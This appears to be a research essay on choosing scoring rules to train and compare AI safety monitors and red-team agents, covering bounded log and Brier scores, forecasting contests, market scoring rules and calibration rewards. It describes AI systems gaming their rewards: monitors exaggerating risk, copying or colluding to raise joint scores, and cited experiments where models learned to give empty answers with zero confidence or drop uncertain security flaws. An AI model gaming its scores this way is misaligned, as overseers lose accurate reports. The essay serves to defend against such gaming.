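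If *R*(*c*) is the average charge per case at threshold *c*, net benefit per case equals the base rate minus *R*(*c*)/(1 − *c*). Below a threshold of 5%, dividing by 1 − *c* changes the charge by at most about 5%, so for a safety monitor the choice between the two measures is mostly a matter of convenience. A decision curve is easier to discuss with the people who set the threshold, while a bounded score gives the single number needed for training.

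### What the monitor stops learning

A bounded score does not reward accuracy outside the range. If the informative monitor reported 60% for each of its alarms instead of 8.3%, its bounded score would be the same. But anyone who relied on those reports to stop agents with a risk above 50% would stop 999 safe agents.

A developer who knows about the second decision can include it in the score. Brümmer and Doddington describe a spike of weight at one threshold as a single application, and several spikes as a mixture of applications. A developer could keep the weight between 0.1% and 5% and add a spike at 50%. The monitor would then lose reward for reporting 60%, but the score still wouldn't reward it for distinguishing a 10% risk from a 40% one.

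Every threshold needs some weight to cover decisions that nobody has thought of yet. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) states that a score is strictly proper if its weight is positive almost everywhere. A tiny weight is enough in theory but creates only a tiny incentive. Adding one-tenth of the ordinary log score would take about 65 points from the monitor that reports 60%, compared with the 302 it gains over the baseline under the bounded score. Adding one-hundredth would take 6.5 points.

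### Paying for more evidence

Even a strictly proper score may not make a monitor read transcripts carefully enough. A monitor can honestly report 0.1% for every transcript without reading any of them. If the developer deducts points for computing time to keep monitoring cheap, careful reading is worthwhile only when it raises the expected score by more than the deduction.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg studied which proper scores best encourage an expert to gather evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the full results, and *Will it Rain Tomorrow?* (Noarov, 2020) explains the model with a weather forecaster who pays for each run of a simulation. In the general version, an expert must state the probability that a coin will land heads tomorrow, and can flip it today as many times as they like at a fixed cost per flip. At the start, every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally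 likely, so after *n* flips with *h* heads the honest report is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The expert stops when another flip would add less to the expected score than it costs.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of the score, which is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)) for the log score at a true probability *q*. When flips are cheap, their number is approximately

$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)\times\text{curvature}}{2\times\text{cost per flip}}}$$

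Under the log score, *q*(1 − *q*) cancels out, so the expert makes as many flips for a 0.1% risk as for a 50% one. Under the Brier score, the expert makes about a sixteenth as many flips at 0.1% as at 50%. Evidence also has steeply diminishing returns. The typical error is proportional to the fourth root of the cost per flip, so halving the error requires cutting that cost to a sixteenth.

To compare scores, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg scaled each one so that an expert who never flips the coin gets zero and one who knows the coin perfectly averages 1. The best rule depends on which errors matter. The rule that gives the smallest average error penalises assigning a tiny probability to what happened even more harshly than the log score does. On a scale where this rule gets 1, the log score gets 0.970 and the Brier score 0.905. If large errors matter far more than small ones, the best rule is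 flatter near 0 and 1. When the error is raised to the sixteenth power, the Brier score gets 0.999 and the log score 0.982.

We can learn little about rare danger from these overall ratings because the model assumes that all probabilities are equally likely, so only 1% of cases have a risk below 1%. The expert also starts at 50%, and would need 998 flips without a head to reach 0.1%, the estimate a safety monitor starts from. Noarov admits that chances of rain aren't uniformly distributed either. The model also covers only scores that treat the two outcomes symmetrically. The formula for the number of flips is more useful here because it applies to each level of risk separately, and it favours the log score.

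### The best score for a known base rate

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) allows any prior whose average the designer knows. The expert only chooses whether to look. The score must stay between 0 and 1, because without a limit the designer could create any incentive by multiplying the score. The best rule maximizes how much looking raises the expected score.

That rule is V-shaped, meaning that its expected score, plotted against the expert's belief, forms two straight lines that meet at the prior. In the running example, one version scores yes-or-no alarms with the threshold at the base rate. A correct alarm earns 1 point, a false alarm loses about 0.001, and silence scores 0. The informative monitor earns 89 points, which is its score on Peirce's measure multiplied by the 100 dangerous transcripts. No proper score with the same limits gives a monitor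 a stronger incentive to look.

The next table compares other scores on the same scale. "Clipped" means that the developer moves reports outside the range to the range's nearest end.

| Score, scaled to stay between 0 and 1 | Points gained by looking at all 100,000 transcripts |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no payoff, threshold 0.1% (the best rule) | 89 |
| Yes-or-no payoff, threshold 1% | 80 |
| Log, clipped to 0.1–5% | 77 |
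| Brier, clipped to 0.1–5% | 64 |
| Log, clipped at one in a million from 0 and 1 | 27 |
| Brier | 7 |

Under the Brier score, the monitor would read a transcript closely only if the effort counted as a loss of less than 0.00007 points. The best rule would still get it to read closely if the effort counted for about 12 times as much. Since the points aren't wages, a developer could multiply the Brier score by 12 to make up the difference, but the largest penalties would grow by the same factor.

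The best rule for effort has the same drawback as any yes-or-no payoff, which is that all reports on the same side of the prior get the same reward. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows this, and also shows that a rule of this type remains optimal for an expert who dislikes risk. The bounded log score provides about an eighth less incentive for effort, but it rewards accurate probabilities between 0.1% and 5%, which seems a good trade for most developers.

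The base rate may be uncertain, and for a danger as rare as sabotage a developer may have little more than an upper estimate. In that case the developer should guess high. If the true rate is 0.1%, setting the threshold at 0.2% reduces the gain from looking only from 89 points to 88. Setting it at 0.05% lets a monitor earn 50 points by flagging everything without reading it, so looking adds only about 39.

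Li and colleagues also defend the Brier score for designers who must choose a score without knowing the prior. Its worst-case incentive is then at least 1/32 of what any other score could guarantee. This is reassuring for a general-purpose forecasting contest, but a developer who knows that the probability of danger is well below 1% can choose a score that gives a much stronger incentive.

Many monitors check each transcript for several kinds of danger, such as sabotage, deception and evasion of monitoring. Averaging a separate score for each kind can give the expert a very weak incentive to look, because one useful discovery changes only a small part of the total. Li and colleagues propose letting the expert choose, after looking, which one of the questions to be scored on. If the expert's only choice about effort is whether to look, this provides at least an eighth of the best possible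 incentive. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) covers experts who decide separately how hard to work on each question. In that case, the best generalisation of the rule may require several correct predictions instead of one, and working out which questions deserve effort can be computationally intractable.

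## Rewarding dissent that adds information

The scores so far depend only on a monitor's own reports and the outcomes. Developers also compare monitors, for instance when they deploy whichever did best on a test or keep the best of several trained versions. These comparisons can encourage monitors to exaggerate even when the score is proper, and they can make a monitor whose dissent is mostly noise look like the best one available.

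### When only the best monitor wins

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues give a simple example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021). One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, another believes it has a 90% chance, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Lichtendahl and Winkler found in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards zero or one.

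When danger is rare, a contest between two monitors rewards understating the risk. If both believe a transcript has an 8% risk and one reports 8%, the other can report 7.9% and win 92% of the time. In a larger group, some monitors gain by exaggerating the risk. Suppose 100 monitors compete over this transcript and ties are broken at random. If all of them report zero, each has a 1% chance of winning, but a monitor that alone reports danger has an 8% chance. Others then have a reason to join it, until eight monitors report certain danger and 92 report certain safety, even though all 100 believe the risk is 8%. Each then has a 1% chance again and can't do better by switching.

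People do exploit such contests. Andrew Landgraf, who built the winning entry in a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, told the organisers that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) estimated the effect by simulation. In a tournament of five questions against about 30 rivals, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them and 17.3% of the time by distorting two answers. In another simulation, 35 forecasters answered ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who randomly changed their answer on the question nearest to 50% to either 0% or 100% were the most successful at reaching the top five. Skilled forecasters who answered honestly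 did worst, behind even the unskilled ones.

Adding questions reduces the advantage of distorting reports, but when the danger is rare, the number of dangerous cases matters more than the total number of questions. In the running example, a test with 1,000 transcripts contains one dangerous transcript on average, so a single lucky report can decide the ranking.

Competition also discourages forecasters from explaining their forecasts, since rivals can use the explanations. Sempere and Lawsen found that five of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast. Reviewers need a monitor's explanations to check its alarms quickly, so a developer shouldn't let competing monitors read each other's explanations.

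Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a deterministic rule can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. They instead propose a lottery in which a better proper score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. When there are many independent events, they hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win the prize.

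When the danger is rare, the lottery needs a very large number of transcripts to reliably favor the better monitor. The lottery requires a bounded score, which rules out the ordinary log score. Under the Brier score, the informative monitor leads a monitor that always reports 0.1% by only seven points in 100,000 transcripts. Over that many lotteries, the result would depend almost entirely on luck, and the informative monitor would win about 51% of the time. With the log score clipped to the range from 0.1% to 5%, it would win about 60% of the time. A developer training monitors doesn't need to limit the reward to one winner, so they can avoid the problem by rewarding each monitor with its own score.

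### Subtracting a rival's score or dividing by it

Some relative scores still reward honest reporting. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak propose paying each forecaster their own proper score minus the average of the others' scores. A forecaster who can't influence the others' scores does best by reporting honestly.

The subtraction rewards copying. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, under the Brier score, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question can score at least as well as the others do on average by reporting the mean of their forecasts. If two monitors report 0.1% and 8%, a third that reports 4.05% beats their average score by 0.0016, whether the transcript is dangerous or safe. This extra reward equals the variance of the other reports, so it is largest when the other monitors disagree most. A forecaster could also lower the average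 they are compared with by making bad forecasts from fake accounts.

Dividing by the other forecasts is worse. An international project that tests earthquake forecasts has ranked them with a parimutuel gambling score, which treats forecasts as bets that share a common pool. If *p* is one forecast and *p̄* is the average of all of them, including *p*, the reward is

$$\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{\bar p}-1 & \text{if the event happens}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1-p}{1-\bar p}-1 & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

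Serafini and colleagues show that with three or more forecasts this score is improper. If the true probability is *q*, the expected reward is

$$\frac{(p-\bar p)(q-\bar p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

A forecaster who knows the average is too low therefore earns more by reporting above it, and can earn still more by reporting above the true risk. Suppose ten monitors assess transcripts with a true risk of 0.1%, and the other nine report 0.05%. The tenth monitor earns the most by reporting about 0.26%, which earns roughly twice as much as the honest 0.1%. If the other nine report 0.2%, it earns the most by reporting zero. Serafini and colleagues call these two distortions "crying wolf" and "false reassurance", and find that the range of wrong forecasts that can beat the true one grows with the number of competitors.

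The gambling score is proper with only two forecasts, but ranking several forecasts by their scores against a common reference makes it biased again. Serafini and colleagues extended their 10,000-case comparison of forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% to this score, using a reference forecast of 0.5%. When the true probability was 0.1%, the score had a 33% chance of clearly favouring the lower forecast and less than a 0.01% chance of clearly favouring the correct one. A developer who uses this score to compare every new monitor with an old one that exaggerates risk could likewise favour monitors whose forecasts are too low. Subtracting the old monitor's Brier or log score from each new monitor's score would not cause this bias, because it changes every score by the same amount.

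### Judging monitors after a disaster

After a serious incident, investigators ask which monitors gave a warning. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that this question favours whoever always predicts disaster. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The best possible forecaster knew the predictable part. Another knew only the overall distribution of outcomes, and an "extremist" added a large constant to the best forecast.

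| Forecaster | Log loss, all cases | Log loss, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Overall distribution only | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist had by far the worst record overall, but the best one on the extreme outcomes. Restricting the log score to extreme outcomes makes it improper, and so does giving those outcomes extra weight. For a monitor that believes the risk is *q*, if each dangerous case counts *w* times as much as a safe one, the best report is

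$$\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}$$

With a weight of 999 and a true risk of 0.1%, the best report is 50%. If only dangerous cases count, it is 100%.

Giving dangerous cases extra weight does little harm if the weight is known, because the developer can convert the reports back, as with a training set that contains extra dangerous cases. But if investigations begin only after disasters, safe cases get no weight, so a monitor can score best by always reporting 100%, and the developer can't recover its honest estimate. Lerch and colleagues restored the correct ranking by using proper scores that emphasise high thresholds instead of high outcomes. The bounded Brier and log scores work on the same principle.

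The dilemma is most serious when outcomes are hard to predict. When enough of the simulated outcome was predictable, the best forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases. The bias should therefore be smaller for reward hacking than for sandbagging, which is harder to detect.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. In the running example, 8.3% of the transcripts to which the informative monitor gave an 8.3% risk were dangerous. An investigator who looked at only the 100 dangerous transcripts would find that the monitor had given them an average risk of 7.4%, and might wrongly conclude that it badly underestimates danger.

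### The record of people who called rare events

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. People who consider all the evidence seldom make extreme predictions, so those who occasionally get one right tend to be people who overreact to what they see. They tested this in two laboratory experiments and on economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*, which provide some real-world evidence for it.

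Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to predict a rise in inflation, and credited a visit to a jeans producer that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. But he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises Fang's warning that forecasting awards could go to "a procession of cranks".

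Inflation and interest rates are hard to predict, so these results may understate how strongly a correct warning indicates a good monitor. But even when some monitors are very good, selecting on a single success mostly finds lucky ones. If 1,000 monitors each flag a random 10% of transcripts, about 100 of them will flag any given dangerous transcript. About ten will flag both of two dangerous transcripts, and there is a 63% chance that at least one will flag all of three.

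Suppose instead that one of the 1,000 monitors is the informative one. It catches a given dangerous transcript 90% of the time, but if we pick at random from the monitors that caught the transcript, the chance of picking the informative one is less than 1%. This is the same calculation as for precision, except that the rare thing to detect is a good monitor. Safe transcripts quickly help identify the informative monitor, because on 1,000 of them it raises about ten false alarms, while each of the others raises about 100.

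### Paying for a better estimate

A developer still wants monitors to disagree with the prevailing estimate when they have evidence against it. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule rewards this by paying for the change in score. Each forecaster sees the current estimate and may replace it. As Hanson (2007) explains in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, the forecaster receives the score of the new estimate and pays the score of the old one. With the log score, the reward for changing the risk from *p*<sub>old</sub> to *p*<sub>new</sub> is

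$$\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} & \text{if dangerous}\\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} & \text{if safe}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the current estimate for a transcript is the base rate, 0.1%, and a monitor raises it to 8%. If the transcript is dangerous, the monitor earns ln 80, or 4.38. If it is safe, the monitor loses 0.082, though the developer can deduct this loss only if someone has established that the transcript was safe. A monitor that repeats the 0.1% estimate earns zero either way.

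| True risk | Average reward for reporting 8% | Average reward for reporting the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.078 | 0 |
| 1.85% | 0 | 0.036 |
| 3% | 0.052 | 0.073 |
| 8% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Random dissent loses 0.078 per transcript on average, while dissent that correctly puts the risk at 8% gains 0.27. Under the log score, reporting 8% breaks even when the true risk is about 1.85%, so a monitor can report a 3% risk as 8% and still gain, though it would gain more by reporting 3%. Under the Brier score, the break-even point would be 4.05%, halfway between the old and new estimates, which leaves less room for exaggeration here too.

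For a single monitor that always starts from 0.1%, this reward is just its log-score gain or loss against the baseline. Market scoring is useful when several monitors report in turn, because each later monitor earns a reward only for improving on the reports before it. If the contrarian reports before a better monitor, the better monitor can earn points by undoing the contrarian's changes.

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the rule as a simple scoring rule when one person reports and an automated market maker when many do. The total payment is the final estimate's score minus the starting estimate's score, because the intermediate scores cancel out. If the starting estimates are accurate, the monitors' combined reward over the 100,000 transcripts can't exceed about 791 points on average, however many monitors take part. They would earn that maximum by identifying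 every dangerous transcript with certainty.

### Copied alarms and the order of reporting

An exact copy of the informative monitor would gain the same 378 points as the original under the ordinary log score, even though it tells the developer nothing new. Under the market rule, the copy gains nothing if it reports after the original. Suppose a second monitor has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the original and reviews its 1,089 alarms.

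| Second monitor | Points gained on the 1,089 alarms |
|---|---|
| Makes its errors independently | 228 |
| Has an error correlation of 0.42 with the original | 51 |
| Exact copy | 0 |

The correlation of 0.42 is the average from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. These gains depend on the second monitor correctly accounting for how much its errors overlap with the original's. If it treated a correlated alarm as independent evidence, it would overstate the risk enough to lose points.

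The rule doesn't establish who found the evidence, so a copy that reported before the original would collect the entire reward. If the developer always runs the monitors in the same order, the last one may also receive too little reward to learn from, even if it would be the best monitor on its own.

Monitors that can choose when to report may also delay, and the best time to report depends on whether their evidence overlaps. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that when each piece of evidence is worth less once others are known, traders who respond optimally to one another reveal what they know as soon as they can. If they wait, someone else may report much the same thing. When two pieces of evidence are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, waiting can earn a trader a higher reward. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) analyses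 two traders under the log version of Hanson's rule, where one trader can report both before and after the other, and finds an equilibrium in which that trader waits until the end.

In an extreme case, a transcript is dangerous if exactly one of two clues is present, and each monitor can see only one clue. Each clue is independently present half of the time, so the risk is 50%. The monitor that reports first still believes the risk is 50% after checking its clue, so it earns zero, even if it discloses whether its clue is present. With that disclosure, the second monitor can work out whether the transcript is dangerous, and it earns ln 2, or about 0.69. Something similar could happen if one monitor reads an agent's reasoning and another reads its code, and neither looks suspicious alone.

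Allowing each monitor only one report, at a time set by the developer, removes the reason to wait, but it doesn't give the first monitor much reason to look for its half of the evidence. The developer could run the monitors in every order and average each one's rewards, which in this example would give them 0.35 each. Economists call this average a Shapley value, and Sempere and Lawsen suggest scores that approximate it to encourage forecasters to cooperate. The compute needed to run every order grows quickly, since five monitors have 120 possible orders, but the developer could estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

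### Collusion

Monitors that are rewarded separately can gain by colluding. Suppose one monitor estimates a 0.1% chance that a transcript is dangerous and another estimates 8.3%. If both report the average, 4.2%, their combined log reward is higher than if each had reported its own estimate, by 3.06 if the transcript is dangerous and by 0.002 if it is safe. The developer never learns that they disagreed.

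In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) credit earlier researchers with proving that every strictly proper score allows such a sure gain when experts disagree and are rewarded separately. Neyman and Roughgarden's reward rule prevents it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains that one part of the rule makes a group's total reward depend only on the average of its reports, so the group gains nothing by moving the reports closer together without changing their average. The other part ensures that changing the average lowers the group's reward under at least one outcome.

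Under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, colluding experts could still accept a possible loss in return for a higher average reward. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) points this out and proposes mechanisms that prevent it.

The market rule protects against sure gains in a simpler way. If monitors report one after another with no outsider between them, their combined reward depends only on the estimates they started and ended with. Splitting a change among several monitors therefore doesn't increase the total, and any points one monitor gains by correcting another's deliberate mistake are points the other lost.

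This protection disappears if the developer sets negative rewards to zero. Suppose the current estimate is a correct 8%. One monitor lowers it to 0.1%, and its partner raises it back to 8%. If the transcript is dangerous, the partner gains 4.38 and the first monitor should lose 4.38. Without that loss, the pair earns a net reward for restoring an estimate that was already correct. The same thing happens if the developer trains only the partner on its reward and ignores the first monitor's loss.

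### A poor starting estimate

Hanson advises whoever funds the rule to start from their own beliefs, because any other starting point raises the expected payment. If the developer starts every transcript at 1% when the true base rate is 0.1%, a monitor can earn about 674 points over the 100,000 transcripts by changing every estimate to 0.1%. That is more than the 378 points the informative monitor earns for telling transcripts apart. If the developer started at 0.2%, the same correction would earn only about 31 points.

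An honest report is still best whatever the starting estimate, and a poor one doesn't change how monitors rank if each begins from it separately. But when monitors report in turn, the first is rewarded for correcting the base rate, and can look better than a later monitor that finds real evidence. The developer can prevent this by running a baseline monitor first and giving no reward for its correction.

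A starting estimate of zero would be far more harmful, because under the log score any monitor that raised it would earn an infinite reward if the transcript turned out to be dangerous. Any lower limit the developer sets on monitors' reports therefore has to apply to the starting estimate too.

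## Red-team agents that choose what to report

A monitor has to assess whatever transcript the developer gives it, but a red-team agent searches for flaws and decides which claims to make. This freedom undermines scores that work well for monitors. Under the Brier score, an agent that honestly reports probability *q* for a claim scores −*q*(1 − *q*) on average, which is below the maximum of zero unless the agent is certain. A red-team agent can avoid this loss by never making an uncertain claim.

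Suppose an agent is testing a company's coding assistant and finds signs that one customer can read another's files. If it reports this with its honest probability of 60%, its expected score is −0.24 under the Brier score and −0.67 under the log score. If it reports that the assistant's calculator can delete the company's backups, and gives this a probability of 0%, it gets a perfect score of zero under both. It would also get zero for reporting a spelling mistake on the help page with 100% confidence. Training on calibration alone would teach the agent to leave out the possible security flaw and file reports like these instead.

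Under every strictly proper score, an agent that reports honestly expects the highest reward when it is certain, at either 0% or 100%, because expected reward is a convex function of the agent's probability. The Brier and log scores give the same expected reward at both extremes, so the developer has to raise the reward at 100% by adding a reward for claims that turn out to be right, and then make sure that reports of spelling mistakes don't earn it.

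### Empty answers with perfect calibration

The evidence for this exploit comes from models that answer questions. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) further trained a model that answered 63% of a set of HotpotQA questions correctly, using the Brier score as the only reward. For each question, the model gave an answer and its confidence that the answer was right. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, but so did its Brier loss and calibration error, and zero is the best possible score on both.

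The collapse didn't occur when the reward applied only to the part of the output in which the model assessed its answer and stated its confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62% because the reward no longer influenced the answers. A developer could train a red-team agent's search and its stated probabilities on separate rewards in the same way. In these experiments, though, a single combined reward produced better calibration.

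### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

The combined reward is

$$\text{reward} = z-(q-z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A correct answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns nothing. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct and the model states this honestly, its expected reward is

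$$p\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]-(1-p)\,p^2 = p^2$$

Damani and colleagues prove that this reward has two useful properties. Whatever answer the model gives, its expected reward is highest when it states the true probability that the answer is correct. When it states that probability, its expected reward is highest if it gives the answer most likely to be correct.

The calibration term has to be bounded. The reward for a correct answer must be at least as large as the most by which the penalty for a correct answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong answer given with the same confidence, *q*. Under the Brier score this gap is (1 − *q*)² − *q*², or 1 − 2*q*, which never exceeds 1. Under the log score it is ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. With the log score and a reward of 1, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns more by giving a deliberately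 wrong answer with 0% confidence. A developer could still use the log score by limiting how extreme the reported confidence can be, but if that caps the penalty at 13.8, the reward for a correct answer would have to be at least 13.8.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and was asked to predict the next one. If it was unsure, it could output −1 with 0% confidence. Trained with the log version, the model answered −1 nearly every time and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier version, it was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, the log version didn't collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, slightly below the Brier version's 62.1%.

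The main experiments compared the Brier version with a reward for correctness alone, using a model with seven billion parameters.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
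| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The model lost almost no accuracy and became much better calibrated, but its calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects is still large. Red-team agents look for unfamiliar problems, so a developer should expect their stated probabilities to be less well calibrated than in tests on the training material.

The loss in accuracy can also be larger. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained three models on mathematics with the same reward. Compared with training on correctness alone, accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower for one model, two points lower for another and more than seven points lower for the third (52.1% instead of 59.5%). The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

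### Thirteen rewards on the same questions

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues made a broader comparison. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 13 rewards on each of four question sets, and repeated part of the work on two other small models. The question sets included BigMath and DeepMath, which are collections of mathematics problems, and HotpotQA-Modified, a version of HotpotQA with two source passages removed at random so that the model sometimes lacked the facts it needed.

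The table gives Qwen 2.5's accuracy after training, on the hardest questions in each set.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | 27.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
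| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 31.4% | 42.6% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
| Correctness + Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

Used alone, each proper score destroyed the model's accuracy on every set. Adding a reward for correctness prevented this only when the reward was large enough relative to the calibration term. If the Brier score is doubled, a model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. Multiplying the log score by 0.19 was safe because the model could not state a confidence below about 0.5%, which limits the penalty.

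The two rewards with too strong a calibration term did little damage on BigMath and the ordinary HotpotQA. The theory doesn't fully explain why. On the hardest BigMath questions, the model was right only about a third of the time and would have earned more by giving up, but it mostly didn't learn to do so. Tan and colleagues don't establish when the exploit appears in practice, so a developer who tries such a reward once and sees no collapse can't assume it is safe on other material.

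A partial collapse may also be hard to notice. On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the Brier score made the model lose 16% of its correct answers to easy questions and 54% of its correct answers to hard ones. Tan and colleagues found answers such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence, and warn that overall accuracy could rise during training while the model gives up on particular questions. A red-team agent that behaved like this would keep reporting obvious flaws but stop pursuing subtle ones.

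A reward can also be safe in theory and still perform badly. One of the 13 rewards gives *q* for a correct answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, and Tan and colleagues prove that a model can't gain from deliberately answering wrongly under it. But the model trained on it answered only 33% of the easy DeepMath questions correctly, compared with 53% for the model rewarded for correctness alone.

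### From answers to alarms

Neither group trained a red-team agent, so applying their results to alarms is an inference. The models answered questions that someone else had chosen, and a program or another model could check each answer against a known solution. A red-team agent also chooses the subject, so the exploit should be at least as easy for it to find. But developers usually start from a capable agent with instructions to look for serious flaws, and it might take a lot of training to override those instructions.

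The closest equivalent for alarms is to replace "correct" with "confirmed as true, new and serious". Let *z* be 1 if reviewers confirm all three and 0 otherwise, and let *q* be the probability the agent gives to that outcome. The developer pays *V* for a confirmed finding and charges *k* for reviewing each report:

$$\text{reward} = Vz-(q-z)^2-k$$

An agent that reports nothing earns zero. The table uses a payment of 1 and a review charge of 0.01.

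| Report | Stated probability | Calibration term only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, new and serious | 80% | −0.04 | 0.95 |
| Serious if true, but false | 80% | −0.64 | −0.65 |
| True but trivial | 0% | 0 | −0.01 |
| Plainly false | 0% | 0 | −0.01 |
| No report | | 0 | 0 |

If the agent's 80% claims are right 80% of the time, it earns 0.63 per report on average. If it were scored on calibration alone, it would lose 0.16 per report and do better by reporting nonsense. An agent that exaggerates a trivial flaw loses as much as it would for a false alarm. For example, it loses 0.65 if it gives the spelling mistake an 80% chance of being serious.

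Without the review charge, an honest report would never lose points on average, however unlikely its claim. An agent could submit 10,000 claims with a 1% chance each, earning one point in total on average and using up 10,000 reviews. With a charge of 0.01, a claim is worth submitting only if its chance of confirmation is above 10%, since *p*² must exceed the charge. The charge is the same whatever probability the agent states, so it gives the agent no reason to misstate it.

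Tan and colleagues describe another way to set a threshold, for models that should abstain when unsure. It adjusts the rewards for correct and wrong answers separately. For a 10% threshold on the Brier version, this would give a reward of 0.01 for a wrong answer with 0% confidence. That is reasonable when the wrong answer is "I don't know" and the number of questions is fixed. But a red-team agent could collect 0.01 for every absurd claim it invented and reported with 0% confidence, so a flat deduction for each claim is safer.

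The payment for a confirmed finding should be at least 1. At 0.5, an honest report with less than a 50% chance of confirmation has a negative expected reward even without the review charge. Doubling the Brier score causes the same problem. A larger payment doesn't remove the incentive to report honestly, and it may suit very serious flaws. With a payment of 20 and a charge of 0.2, the agent would submit any claim with more than about a 1% chance of confirmation. But accuracy would then account for only a small part of the reward. Overstating a 1% chance as 20% would reduce the agent's reward by only 0.036 on average, compared with a payment of 20 for a confirmed finding.

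The reward for findings and the calibration term also have to refer to the same event. Suppose the developer rewards only serious findings but scores the agent's stated probability against whether the claim is true. A lead with a 50% chance of being true, and a 30% chance of being serious if true, would earn 0.15 on average and lose 0.25 for uncertainty, so the agent would abandon it. If the stated probability is instead scored against whether the finding is confirmed as both true and serious, which has a 15% chance, the same lead earns about 0.02 before the review charge.

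If findings did not have to be new, an agent that found one serious flaw could report it a thousand times. Market scoring rules handle repetition by rewarding only changes to the current estimate, but no estimate exists for a flaw that nobody has thought of. Reviewers therefore have to keep a record of confirmed flaws and decide whether two reports describe the same one. An agent could still split a flaw into ten smaller reports, so the developer should give only one reward per underlying cause.

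### Real bugs and invented ones

OpenAI's CriticGPT is an early example of a model trained to choose its own criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and rated several critiques of the code. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions were used to reward the critic. Planting the bugs gave the contractors known errors to check the critiques against, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

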